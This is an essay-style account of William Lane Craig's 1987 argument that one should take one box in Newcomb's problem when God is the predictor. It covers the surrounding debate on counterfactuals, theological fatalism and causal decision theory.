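# William Lane Craig's 1987 defence of one-boxing from divine foreknowledge

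## Newcomb's problem and the argument from foreknowledge to fatalism

William Lane Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) argues that God can know beforehand what people will do and still leave them free to do otherwise. Craig, a philosopher of religion, uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In the puzzle, a person chooses between taking one box and taking two, and the contents depend on a prediction of that choice. Craig supposes that the predictor is God and argues that the rational choice is then one box. He also argues that one box is right when the predictor is an ordinary being with an excellent record, and that a choice God foreknows is still free. A reader can accept some of these claims without the others, and knowing which choice is rational might tell us little about whether it is free.

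The paper appeared in *Philosophia* (volume 17, pages 331 to 350). In the same year Craig published *The Only Wise God*, a book for a wider audience that defends the same view of foreknowledge and freedom. *Divine foreknowledge and human freedom* (Craig 1990), a longer scholarly book published by Brill, devotes a chapter to Newcomb's problem, with headings in much the same order as the paper. That chapter follows nine others on fatalism, backward causation and the necessity of the past, which readers of the paper do not have.

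### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

Nozick imagines a being whose predictions have, so far as anyone knows, never failed. In Craig's labels, box B1 holds $1,000, and box B2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take B2 alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The being put the million in B2 if it predicted one-boxing, and left B2 empty if it predicted that the chooser would two-box or would randomise, for example by tossing a coin. The chooser knows these rules but not what the being predicted.

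| | State A: the being predicted B2 alone | State B: the being predicted B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take B2 alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take B1 and B2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to follow the expected utility principle and choose the act whose outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest total value. Suppose the being is right nine times in ten, whichever choice it is predicting, and that value is proportional to money.

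- B2 alone: (0.9 × $1,000,000) + (0.1 × $0) = $900,000.
- B1 and B2: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000.

One-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing, and it would still have the higher value with a far less reliable predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the expected value of one-boxing is *p* × $1,000,000 and that of two-boxing is (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

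The dominance principle instead supports two-boxing. Under this principle, a chooser should prefer an act that is at least as good as the alternative in every state of the world and better in some. The being has already either put the million in B2 or left it empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. If the million is there, the chooser gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If B2 is empty, the chooser gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

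Nozick strengthened the arguments for both choices. In favour of taking B2 alone, he supposed that everyone who had done so became a millionaire, while the "shrewdies" who reasoned by dominance and took both boxes left with $1,000. In favour of taking both, he supposed that B2 has a glass back and that a friend can see inside from the far side. Whatever the friend sees, she must hope that the chooser takes both boxes.

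Martin Gardner's March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's survey of readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both; the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Many one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that a convinced two-boxer expects to find B2 empty and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

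Nozick began as a lukewarm two-boxer and by the 1990s, according to Slate, wanted to give both arguments some weight. He reasoned that two-boxers would switch to one box if B1 held only $1, and that most one-boxers would switch to two if it held $900,000. The second point is weaker than it looks, because with $900,000 in B1 the expected utility principle itself recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

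### Evidence and influence

Dominance reasoning fails in some cases. A student who argues that she will either pass or fail tomorrow's exam, and that either way she would rather have spent tonight at the cinema, ignores the fact that studying affects whether she passes. One response to Newcomb's problem is therefore to restrict the dominance principle to cases of probabilistic independence, in which each state has the same probability whichever act the person performs. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this condition, because if the predictor is right nine times in ten, the probability that B2 holds the million is 0.9 for a one-boxer and 0.1 for a two-boxer. Craig cites James Cargile, Doris Olin and others who pressed this objection to two-boxing.

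Nozick had considered the restriction and rejected it because of the following case. A man knows that either S or T was his father. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and if S was the father, the son will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. The same gene also makes people inclined to scholarship. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers graduate school. Craig assigns graduate school a value of −20 and baseball −25 if S is the father, and 100 and 95 if T is.

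Graduate school is better by 5 in each state, but choosing it would be evidence that S is the father. Suppose the probability that S is the father is 0.9 if the son goes to graduate school and 0.1 if he plays baseball. Graduate school then has an expected value of (0.9 × −20) + (0.1 × 100) = −8, against (0.1 × −25) + (0.9 × 95) = 83 for baseball. On these figures, the son should choose baseball to avoid a disease that he has already either inherited or not. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since choosing baseball would be favourable evidence about the son's parentage but would not change it.

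In the son's case, the act is causally independent of the state, meaning that it does not influence which state obtains. Nozick concluded that this independence justifies dominance reasoning, even where the act is evidence about the state. Even if the being filled B2 after the choice, the chooser would still have no influence over the contents, provided that the being went by its earlier prediction. Causal decision theory generalises the idea by judging acts by what they bring about, not by what they are evidence for, and its defenders usually take both boxes.

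The example does not settle Newcomb's problem. In his contribution to Gardner's column, Nozick warns that anyone who argues from a clear case to a hard one must explain why the hard case is less clear. He also admitted a flaw in the example: the son's preference for scholarship should already be evidence of the gene, so choosing baseball against his inclination would not reassure him much. Craig still has to answer the example. He grants that in Nozick's original story the choice has no influence on the prediction. His case for taking one box when God is the predictor depends on a different relation between the choice and what the predictor believes.

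### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the argument concerns counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true, or would have been true, if something else were. Philosophers often assess them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A were so, C would be so" is true, roughly, if C holds in the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. But closeness is vague, and people resolve the vagueness in different ways.

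In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, David Lewis (1979) illustrated this with a quarrel. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous when he isn't angry, would help.

Someone who says that Jack would refuse assumes that yesterday's quarrel still happened and that Jim has overcome his pride. Lewis calls this the standard resolution. Someone who says that Jack would help assumes that Jim is as proud as ever and that there was no quarrel. This second answer depends on a backtracking counterfactual, which says that the past would have been different if a later event were different, and it needs a special resolution. Lewis thinks a conversation can make the special resolution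 appropriate for a while, but people soon return to the standard one.

Suppose a woman chose only B2 and found the million. On the standard resolution, if she had taken both boxes, the million would still have been there, the predictor would have been wrong, and she would have received $1,001,000. On the special resolution for Newcomb's problem, the prediction would still have been correct, so B2 would have been empty and she would have received $1,000. Lewis and the philosopher Terence Horgan disagreed over which resolution should guide an ordinary Newcomb choice, and Craig sides with Horgan.

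Lewis held that the past is generally counterfactually independent of the present, but he refused to rule out in advance phenomena that might require exceptions, including time travel and precognition. This matters for Craig because a case in which God foresees the choice might be such an exception.

### From foreknowledge to fatalism

Theological fatalism is the view that if God infallibly foreknows an act, the agent cannot do otherwise. Nelson Pike's 1965 work set off the modern debate. The argument below condenses the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004).

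1. Yesterday God believed that I would do X.
2. God's belief cannot be wrong: necessarily, if he believed that I would do X, I do X.
3. I have no power over the past, and so none over the fact that God believed this.
4. Therefore I cannot do otherwise than X.

If acting freely requires being able to do otherwise, then I do not do X freely. The argument also depends on the principle that whatever necessarily follows from something beyond my power is also beyond my power. Few philosophers have disputed that principle.

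Ordinary foreknowledge creates no such difficulty. A lecturer may know when term begins, but she could have been wrong. The argument requires a believer who could not have been mistaken. An inerrant predictor makes no mistakes but could have made some, whereas an essentially infallible one could not have made any. Craig believes, as he says most theists do, that God is essentially infallible, but he also considers a God who is merely inerrant.

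There are several old replies to the argument. In the sixth century, Boethius placed God outside time, so that God held no belief "yesterday". In the fourteenth, William of Ockham accepted that God has past beliefs but denied that the necessity of the past extends to those about future free acts. Craig's reply is closest to Ockham's. He accepts that God had the belief and could not be wrong, but he disputes the fixity of the past, the principle that nobody can now act so that the past would have been different.

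Two-boxers rely on the same principle, which makes the two puzzles easy to combine. When God is the predictor, the contents of B2 record what he believed, so if those contents are settled whatever the chooser does, his belief is settled too. Two-boxers infer from the principle that the chooser should take the extra $1,000, which assumes that both options are open, whereas fatalists infer that only one is. Nobody can consistently draw both conclusions about a choice foreknown by an essentially infallible God. John Martin Fischer later objected to Craig's assumption that the foreknown choice in the story is free.

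### The predictor as God

The predictor was compared to God from the start. Gregory Benford, a physicist who worked with Newcomb, recalled in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), written with David Wolpert, that Newcomb would take only the box that might hold the million, for "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick, in his text for Gardner, first describes the predictor as a graduate student from another planet and then adds in brackets that "we may imagine that the Being is God". Craig says that Nozick "approves" of the identification, which is a little strong for an aside offering one way to picture the story.

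Some writers concluded that the chooser's freedom is an illusion. In 1972, Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit held that the facts of the story imply that there is no free choice, but that people must behave as if there were. They were one-boxers, and urged Nozick to "join the millionaires' club". In 1978, Don Locke gave a version of the fatalist argument, claiming that once an absolutely infallible predictor has made its prediction, any choice other than the predicted one is as impossible as a different prediction.

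George Schlesinger drew the opposite conclusion, that an infallible and omniscient predictor cannot exist because people do choose freely. He had already brought the puzzle into a discussion of the evidence for theism in *Newcomb's Problem of Choice* (Schlesinger 1977). Craig groups the novelist Isaac Asimov with him, but Asimov's letter to Gardner is more defiance than argument. Asimov, who called himself a determinist, said he would take both boxes. He thought God would almost certainly have foreseen this and left B2 empty, in which case he would have given up a million dollars to express his support for free will. If the million was there, he would have shown that God is not omniscient.

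According to the LessWrong essay *Every one boxer has a price*, James Horne's *Newcomb's Problem as a Theistic Problem* (1983) holds that religiously inclined people favour one box because they see the rewards as an offer of a cooperative relationship. On this account, they are responding to a person rather than a mechanism. That might explain why believers one-box, but it does not address the fatalist argument. Craig's notes cite neither Horne nor Factor's *Newcomb's Paradox and Omniscience* (1978), another early paper linking Newcomb's problem to theology.

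The writer whose dilemma Craig most needs to escape is Dennis Ahern. Writing about Pike and his opponents, Ahern (1979), in *Foreknowledge*, contended that neither side had settled whether foreknowledge and freedom are compatible, and that perhaps nobody would, because the issue is "inherently paradoxical". In Craig's reconstruction, infallible foreknowledge forces a choice between two claims:

- People have control over God's past beliefs, without any backward causation.
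- An otherwise free act becomes unfree simply because someone foreknows it.

Ahern finds both claims implausible, but denying either means accepting the other. Craig replies that this is more than a paradox, because if Ahern's reasoning is correct, foreknowledge entails contradictory conclusions about freedom. He concludes that Ahern ought to reject foreknowledge, as Schlesinger does. This reply is too quick, because two claims can both be hard to believe without both being false, and Ahern says the question remains open. Craig would be right only if Ahern had shown that each claim is false, not just implausible.

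Craig's better answer is to accept the first claim. He holds that a person can act in such a way that God would have believed something different, and that this requires no backward causation.

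## Craig's case for one box when the predictor is God

Nozick allowed dominance reasoning only where the act does not influence which state obtains. Craig accepts that test and argues that the version of the puzzle with God fails it. Unlike the being in the original story, God foresees the choice itself, and he fills B2 or leaves it empty accordingly. If the chooser were going to choose differently, God would have known that and acted on it. She therefore can't reason that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, because whether it is there depends on what she does.

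Craig has to show that the contents of B2 would have been different if the choice had been different. A correlation between the two would not be enough, because the son in the inherited-disease example also faces a correlation, and it gives him no reason to play baseball.

### Plantinga's proof

For this Craig borrows a proof from another philosopher of religion, Alvin Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*. In Craig's numbering it runs:

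- (5) If the chooser were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would take both.
- (6) If she were to take both and God had believed this, he would have put nothing in B2.
- (7) Therefore, if she were to take both, God would have put nothing in B2.

Philosophers write "if A were so, B would be so" as A □→ B. The form of the proof is then A □→ B, (A & B) □→ C, therefore A □→ C. (The online copy of Craig's paper has lost its arrows and prints only the letters.)

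It looks like a simpler form that is invalid for counterfactuals: A □→ B, B □→ C, therefore A □→ C. Suppose Ann ate at a full restaurant last night. If the restaurant had burned down that morning, she would have eaten at home. If she had eaten at home, the restaurant would have had a free table. But it does not follow that if the restaurant had burned down, it would have had a free table. The second conditional concerns the closest worlds in which Ann eats at home, and in those the restaurant is still standing.

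Plantinga's form avoids the problem because the antecedent of its second premise includes A as well as B. By the first premise, B holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. Those worlds are therefore also the closest ones where A and B both hold, so by the second premise C holds in them too. To fit this form, the restaurant argument would need the false premise that if the place had burned down and Ann had eaten at home, there would have been a free table.

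A parallel proof covers the other choice. It starts from Craig's step (8), that if the chooser were to take B2 alone, God would have believed that she would. Given that belief, he would have put the million in B2, so if she were to take B2 alone, she would find the million.

Since the form is valid, only the premises are open to dispute. Plantinga lists several conditions, any of which would guarantee (5) and (8). The strongest is that God is essentially omniscient, meaning that in every possible world he knows all truths and believes nothing false. The weakest is that God would have been omniscient whichever choice the chooser made. Plantinga also stipulates that the other rules of the game would hold whatever the chooser did. On these assumptions, he finds no decent argument for taking both boxes and thinks that only people whose intellects are "clouded by unseemly greed" will resist. He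 is much more cautious about an ordinary predictor with an excellent record, because the rules of the puzzle do not entail that such a being would have foreseen a different choice.

### Does the choice cause the money to be there?

According to Craig, Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, held that one-boxing would be right if causation ran backwards from the choice to the prediction and then forwards from the prediction to the money. In backward causation, the effect comes before its cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Backward Causation*). Few people would dispute one-boxing in such a case. Leslie (1991) sees no paradox if one-boxing is known to cause the earlier prediction of it, and the philosopher Huw Price says in the New Statesman (2025) that "everyone agrees" on one box if the chooser can affect what the predictor did. Mackie's point is an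 objection to Craig only because backward causation is so dubious.

Craig replies that Mackie has confused a causal relation with a semantic one. When the chooser takes B2 alone, her act makes the proposition "she takes B2 alone" true. The future-tense version was true beforehand, and the past-tense version will be true afterwards. Her act is related to all three as a fact is to a truth about it, and facts do not cause truths. God knows all true propositions, so he knew beforehand that she would take B2 alone. Her "influence" on his prediction consists in supplying the truth conditions for something he knows.

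The step from an act to the truth of an earlier prediction about it is convincing. If someone says on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, Tuesday's rain makes the remark true without causing anything on Monday. But the remark would have sounded the same if Tuesday had been dry, whereas God's belief, which is a state of mind, would have been different. Saying that God has the property of knowing all truths means that his beliefs match the truths, but it doesn't explain how they come to match.

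God puts $1,000,000 in B2 because of what he believes, so the step from belief to money is causal. A causal decision theorist can still take account of a chain with one non-causal link. For example, a woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter gives birth. The birth does not cause this in the way it causes tiredness, because being a grandmother means having a grandchild. But if the state pays grandmothers an allowance, the birth brings about the payment, and a family deciding whether to have a child could sensibly count the money. The million in B2 depends on the choice in much the same way, except that God puts it there before the choice is made.

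Plantinga is more cautious than Craig. He points out that whether there was money in a box eighty years ago is a fact strictly about the past, and that the chooser can still act so that it would have been otherwise. He doubts that anyone could now *cause* such a fact to have been otherwise, and he observes that in cases of this kind the act is not sufficient without God's earlier cooperation. But the grandmother's allowance also needs the state's cooperation, and the birth still brings it about. Plantinga does not explore the relation between causation and counterfactuals.

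Under some definitions, Craig's position involves backward causation. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, a discussion of choosers who know their own futures, defines foreknowledge as knowledge caused by the future event. Price treats causes as "just means to ends", so one-boxing counts as a cause of the million if it is a way of getting it. Craig can reject both definitions, but he then has difficulty answering Lewis's objection. In *Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis stipulates that whether the chooser gets the million is "causally independent of what I do now". Craig remarks in his notes that Lewis's objection "would no longer be relevant" if the choice determines God's foreknowledge, because Lewis uses the idea of causal influence "very broadly".

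Craig's replies to Lewis and Mackie need different senses of causal influence. If causal influence includes supplying truth conditions, Lewis's condition fails and the chooser should take one box, but then she does influence the past and Mackie was right. If it does not, Craig has answered Mackie, but the million is still causally independent of the choice and Lewis can still take both boxes.

Craig calls the charge of backward causation "entirely misconceived" and never endorses the idea. Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's problem nevertheless cites his 1987 paper for the suggestion that retrocausality can occur in a world with perfect predictors. The mistake is understandable, because Craig writes that our decisions "determine" what God believed.

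### A predictor who cannot be wrong

Craig has a better answer to Lewis that does not depend on what counts as a cause. Take again the woman who chose B2 alone and found the million, and suppose first that God is merely inerrant. There are possible worlds in which she takes both boxes and God is wrong. On the standard resolution those worlds are the closest, so (5) is false. To keep (5), Craig needs the special resolution. He thinks that even convinced two-boxers must allow it here, because God's predictions come from the choices. *Tachyons, Time Travel, and Divine Omniscience* (1988) gives the general rule that the special resolution is permissible when the later state of affairs is a condition of the earlier one, and that elsewhere the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use it.

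Now suppose that God is essentially infallible. He makes no mistakes in any possible world, so there is no world in which she takes both boxes but he had believed she would take one. Every world in which she takes both therefore has a past that differs from the actual past, at least in what God believed. The standard resolution requires only the closest possible match with the actual past, which here cannot be a perfect match, so it yields (5) and (8) on its own.

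Craig adds that in all the worlds in which he takes both boxes, God predicts this and leaves B2 empty. But infallibility guarantees only that the prediction is correct, so there also seem to be worlds in which God correctly believes that the chooser will take both boxes and puts the million in B2 anyway, out of generosity. These worlds match the actual past better than the ones Craig has in mind, because the million is in B2, as it actually was. If they are possible, the standard resolution makes (6) false, and two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000. To exclude them, Craig needs either Plantinga's stipulation that the rules would hold whatever the chooser did or an argument that God, having announced the rules, could not break them.

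The case also depends less on foreknowledge than Craig's discussion suggests. In the 1988 paper he imagines a being who only guesses which box someone will choose but is essentially incapable of guessing wrongly. The choice has no influence on the guess, and Craig denies that the chooser has the power to bring the guess about. The counterfactuals corresponding to (5) and (8) still hold for this guesser, as they do for God, because there is no possible world in which the guess differs from the choice. So if essential infallibility is the reason for taking one box, explaining how God knows the future adds nothing to the case. That explanation matters only if God is merely inerrant, or if the question is what the chooser has the power to bring about.

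Two-boxers have said that they would take both boxes even from an "infallible" predictor, but they mean only that the predictor is inerrant, meaning that it makes no mistakes, though it could. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave one of the first formulations of causal decision theory, use "infallible" in this weaker sense. They can therefore consistently hold that one of the two counterfactuals is false.

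### The expected utilities

The expected utilities in the original puzzle used the probability of each outcome *given* the act. Stalnaker (1972), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed using the probability that the outcome *would* follow if the person performed the act:

u(A) = P(A □→ S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A □→ Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

Here A is the act, S₁ to Sₙ are its possible outcomes, and u is the value of each. Suppose the chooser is certain of (5) and (8) and certain that God keeps to the rules.

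- B2 alone: (1 × $1,000,000) + (0 × $0) = $1,000,000.
- B1 and B2: (0 × $1,001,000) + (1 × $1,000) = $1,000.

With an ordinary predictor, and on the standard resolution, the same formula favours two-boxing. The probability *q* that the million is there is the same for both acts, because neither would change the contents. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any value of *q*. The two verdicts therefore differ only over which counterfactuals are true.

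A chooser who is unsure about Craig's premises can combine the two calculations. Let *r* be her probability that the contents depend on her choice as (5) and (8) describe, and let *q* now be the probability that the million is there if the contents do not depend on her choice in that way.

- B2 alone: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000.
- B1 and B2: $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000.

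One-boxing is worth more whenever *r* is above 0.001, so someone who thinks there is even a one per cent chance that Craig is right about God should take one box. A strict causal decision theorist would count only causal dependence towards *r*, but her *r* would stay below 0.001 only if she found Craig very unpersuasive.

Two-boxers had granted much of this before Craig wrote. Nozick considered a predictor who looks into the future and sees the choice, and who is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching it happen. He wrote that this case poses no problem: "You take only what is in the second box." In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis writes that two-boxers are persuaded by the ordinary, non-backtracking counterfactual that a person who took only one box would be $1,000 poorer than she will be after taking both. If an essentially infallible God predicts and the rules stay fixed,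 that counterfactual is false, so Lewis's reason for taking both boxes no longer applies. Lewis also answers the taunt that two-boxers end up poor by saying that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. If Craig is right that both options are open to a person whose choice God predicts, she does have that choice. Two-boxers can therefore accept Craig's verdict about God without changing their minds about the original puzzle.

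### The friend who can see inside

Nozick's friend behind the glass hopes that the chooser will take both boxes, and Schlesinger based an objection to one-boxing on her. Suppose that she always advises what is in the chooser's best interests and knows enough to advise well. She advises taking both. Schlesinger argued that if one-boxing is still right, then it is not in the chooser's best interests to do what is in the chooser's best interests, which is a contradiction. He added that the predictor would have to agree with the friend because, having sealed the boxes, the predictor knows that nobody could lose anything by taking both.

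Ahern felt a similar discomfort. A woman who takes only B2 knows as she does so that the two boxes together hold $1,001,000. Afterwards she must say that she would not have got that sum by taking both, and a sceptic will answer that she would have, since the money was there.

Craig replies that Schlesinger's friend and predictor keep the contents fixed while they vary the choice. A friend who understood the situation would see the million and be glad that the chooser was about to take B2 alone. If she saw an empty box, she would be sorry that the chooser was about to blunder by taking both. She would have no reason to hope for either choice, because she would already know from the contents which one the chooser would make. If someone asked the predictor whether the chooser would lose by taking both, he would say yes, because in that case he would not have put the million in.

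This reply works well if God is essentially infallible. The friend in Schlesinger's story hopes that the chooser will take both boxes with the million in B2, but on Plantinga's conditions that combination would never come about, so advice that aims at it is not good advice. The reply is weaker if God is merely inerrant. The friend might then coherently hope to witness God's first mistake, and Craig can rule this out only by insisting on the special resolution, which Schlesinger would dispute.

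Craig's treatment of a chooser who can see into B2 is less convincing. He says that a committed one-boxer would not be tempted to take both boxes, because she would know that if she did, the million she had seen would turn out to be "hallucinatory or in some way unreal". His argument doesn't need this claim. He could have said instead that if she were going to take both, God would have foreseen it and she would have seen that B2 was empty. This version is simpler, but it implies that a chooser who sees the million already knows that she will take only B2, and it is hard to see what she still has to decide.

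### One box from God, two from a scientist

Kuźniar (2024), a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, has since defended one-boxing, but only when the predictor is God. In *Kompatybilizm teologiczny a problem Newcomba* ("Theological Compatibilism and Newcomb's Problem"), he argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor comes to know the future. An outstanding scientist predicts choices from the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world, as astronomers predict the positions of planets. If the chooser had acted differently, those earlier facts and the prediction would have been the same, and the scientist would have been wrong. Kuźniar therefore takes both boxes when the predictor is a scientist. A clairvoyant's knowledge would be an effect of the future choice, and in that case he accepts that a different choice would have meant a different prediction.

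Kuźniar borrows an account from Leibniz, on which God surveys all the possible worlds, chooses one to create, and knows everything that happens in it because he knows which one he chose. So Kuźniar does not treat God as a scientist or a clairvoyant. If the chooser had acted differently, a different world would have been actual, so God would have chosen that world and believed something else about her. This makes (5) and (8) true without any causal influence from the future.

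In Craig's account, God knows what the chooser will do because it is true that she will do it. On the Leibnizian account, God's decision to create this world explains both her choice and his belief about it, much as the gene in the inherited-disease example explains both the scholarship and the early death. A two-boxer might ask why the link between choice and belief gives the chooser a reason to act when the link between scholarship and early death gives the son none. The answer has to be that the gene only makes scholarship likely, whereas no world contains a choice that God did not foresee. This answer depends on God's essential omniscience, as in the case of the infallible guesser.

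Kuźniar cites Craig's *The Only Wise God* in a note, in support of taking one box from God, but does not discuss Craig's 1987 paper. In the same note he raises a doubt about Molinism, Craig's theory of foreknowledge. Molinists hold that free choices are not determined, and that before creating anything God knew what each person would freely do in any circumstances. Kuźniar, following Robert Adams, objects that if choices are undetermined, the most that can be true beforehand is that a person *might* or *probably would* take one box. God would then not have known which choice he was bringing about by creating a world with this chooser in it, and Kuźniar concludes that she should take both boxes. Craig would reject this objection, since he thinks there are truths about what people would do even when their choices are undetermined. But his case for one box needs those truths, or at least truths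 about what people will do, and they are assumed in the Newcomb story.

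## Craig's case for one box when the predictor is not God

Craig also recommends one box in Nozick's original puzzle, where the predictor has an excellent record but does not foresee the choice. This claim is more disputed. His arguments about God do not carry over to it, since an ordinary being could have been wrong. Craig calls the original puzzle "analogous" to the case of the son choosing between graduate school and baseball, in which he agrees that the dominance principle "clearly applies". He therefore has to explain why the chooser should take only B2 even though the son should not play baseball. He answers that the chooser should use the special resolution, on which a different choice would have meant a different prediction.

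### The case for two boxes

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981) starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Craig retells its best-known example in a note. King Solomon has learned that charismatic kings seldom face revolts and that uncharismatic kings often do. Charisma is purely genetic, and committing adultery is evidence of lacking it. Abstaining would be good news about Solomon's throne, but it would not make him charismatic. Gibbard and Harper conclude that it would be irrational to abstain for the sake of that news. They judge an act by its "genuine expected efficacy in bringing about states of affairs the agent wants", not by how welcome the news of it would be. They think Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since one-boxing is good news about B2 but puts nothing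 in it.

Lewis agrees, and like Nozick he denies that the timing of the prediction matters. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, he imagines a replica of the chooser facing a replica of the boxes. The chooser gets the million if and only if the replica declines the thousand. The replica could choose before, during or after the real choice, as long as the chooser has no effect on it. Another person in the same position can serve as a rough replica, which turns the puzzle into a prisoners' dilemma. Each of two people may take $1,000, and each gets a million only if the other declines. Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the two people were. He adds that nobody can dismiss the puzzle as far-fetched, because prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

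Lewis answers the taunt that two-boxers end up poor by saying that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he found that one-boxers need not agree. If the predictor announces that he will now reward whichever choice is irrational under the expected utility principle, and people believe him, that choice will have the higher expected utility and will no longer be irrational under the principle. The predictor therefore can't carry out his plan, and one-boxers can consistently keep treating the two-boxers' poverty as a sign of error. Lewis concludes that "it's a standoff". Craig reports the retort about riches but not this concession.

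Later causal decision theorists have tried to resolve the standoff in their favour. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the mark of a rational person is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. On this view, a one-boxer may go home with $1 million, but she did not create it, and she left $1,000 behind.

### Horgan's argument and its critics

Craig relies on a 1981 paper by Terence Horgan, who tried to justify the special resolution without assuming that one-boxing is right. Horgan argued that because the chooser is almost certain the being has predicted correctly, she should treat worlds in which it errs as irrelevant to her decision. In the closest remaining world where she takes both boxes, she gets $1,000, and in the closest where she takes only B2, she gets $1,000,000. Horgan thought two-boxers had no comparable argument, because they could only repeat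 that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more whatever B2 holds, which is true only on the standard resolution.

Isaac Levi objected that Horgan had reversed a conditional probability. Even if most people acted as the being predicted, it might not have correctly predicted most of the people who made each choice. Suppose a million people play, the being predicts one-boxing for only 100 of them, and nine in ten of its predictions of each kind are right. Of those 100 people, 90 take B2 alone and get the million. But 99,990 of the others also take B2 alone, and they get nothing. One-boxers then average about $899 and two-boxers about $1,011, so even the expected utility principle favours two boxes. Levi held that the original puzzle gives too little information to make either choice rational, a position known as "no-boxing", though he accepted one box if the predictor is inerrant. Maitzen and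 Wilson later went further in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, arguing that the set-up itself generates a regress that leaves the problem ill-formed.

Horgan conceded Levi's point about the usual wording and added the missing conditions, which are that almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, almost everyone who took only B2 got $1,000,000, and the chooser knows this. Richmond Campbell complained that a puzzle with so much built into it can no longer test a decision principle, because anyone who solves it is simply relying on the principle. Craig correctly answers that Nozick had already included these conditions in his story of the millionaires and the shrewdies. The conditions also do less to decide the matter than Campbell feared, since Lewis defines a predictor's reliability as Horgan wanted, as the chooser's confidence that the prediction is right *given* each choice, and still takes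 both boxes.

Ellery Eells argued that Horgan's reasoning was circular. Horgan had said that the chooser's confidence in the prediction is independent of her beliefs about what she will choose. Eells took this to mean that the prediction would be correct whichever choice she made, which already assumes the special resolution. Horgan replied that he meant only that the chooser has evidence that the prediction is right, and that none of this evidence concerns which choice she is likely to make.

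In later work Horgan called this "act-independent knowledge". In the blog post *Against Newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) denies that a deliberating chooser can have it. On this view, she would have to know either both the prediction and her choice, or a mechanism linking them that leaves her nothing to decide. But people often know that two things will match without knowing either one. Someone who owns an accurate thermometer can be confident that it will show tomorrow's temperature without knowing what the temperature will be. Earlier players also deliberated about the boxes, and the being still predicted their choices.

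Horgan can therefore answer the charge of circularity, but his argument also seems to apply to the son. Suppose again that, whichever career the son chooses, it will match his parentage with probability 0.9 (scholarship if S is his father, baseball if T is). He can know this without any view about what he will choose. If he disregards the unlikely worlds in which career and parentage don't match, graduate school goes with an early death and baseball with a healthy life, so he should play baseball. Raising the probability to 0.999 does not make this advice any better. A one-boxer might point to the flaw that Nozick admitted in the example, but that flaw only weakens the correlation and does not explain why a correlation that survived would be a reason to act.

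Eells also proposed his own resolution, on which the closest world where the chooser takes both boxes differs from the actual world only in what that act causes. One-boxing would then require backward causation. Craig calls this question-begging and asks why counterfactual dependence has to be causal. That is a fair question about counterfactuals in general, but the son's case shows that Eells could fairly ask in return why non-causal dependence should guide anyone's choices.

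### Must two-boxers accept principle (13)?

By 1985 Horgan reluctantly described the debate as a "hopeless stalemate". He now thought a two-boxer could consistently refuse to defend the standard resolution on deeper grounds. She could admit that her reason for using it amounts to the claim that she ought to take both boxes, and say that she simply accepts both the reason and the claim. According to thiagovscoelho, Horgan's later essays treat the puzzle as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two genuine principles of rationality.

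Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon. His principle (13) requires anyone choosing a resolution for practical decisions to rely on a normative premise that does not appeal to counterfactuals, since how to interpret counterfactuals is the point at issue. Horgan's argument meets this requirement, but the two-boxer's does not. Craig supports the principle with a case of Horgan's in which taking both boxes leads to the chooser's death. He says a person who rejects (13) may adopt a disastrous decision principle that has no justification beyond itself.

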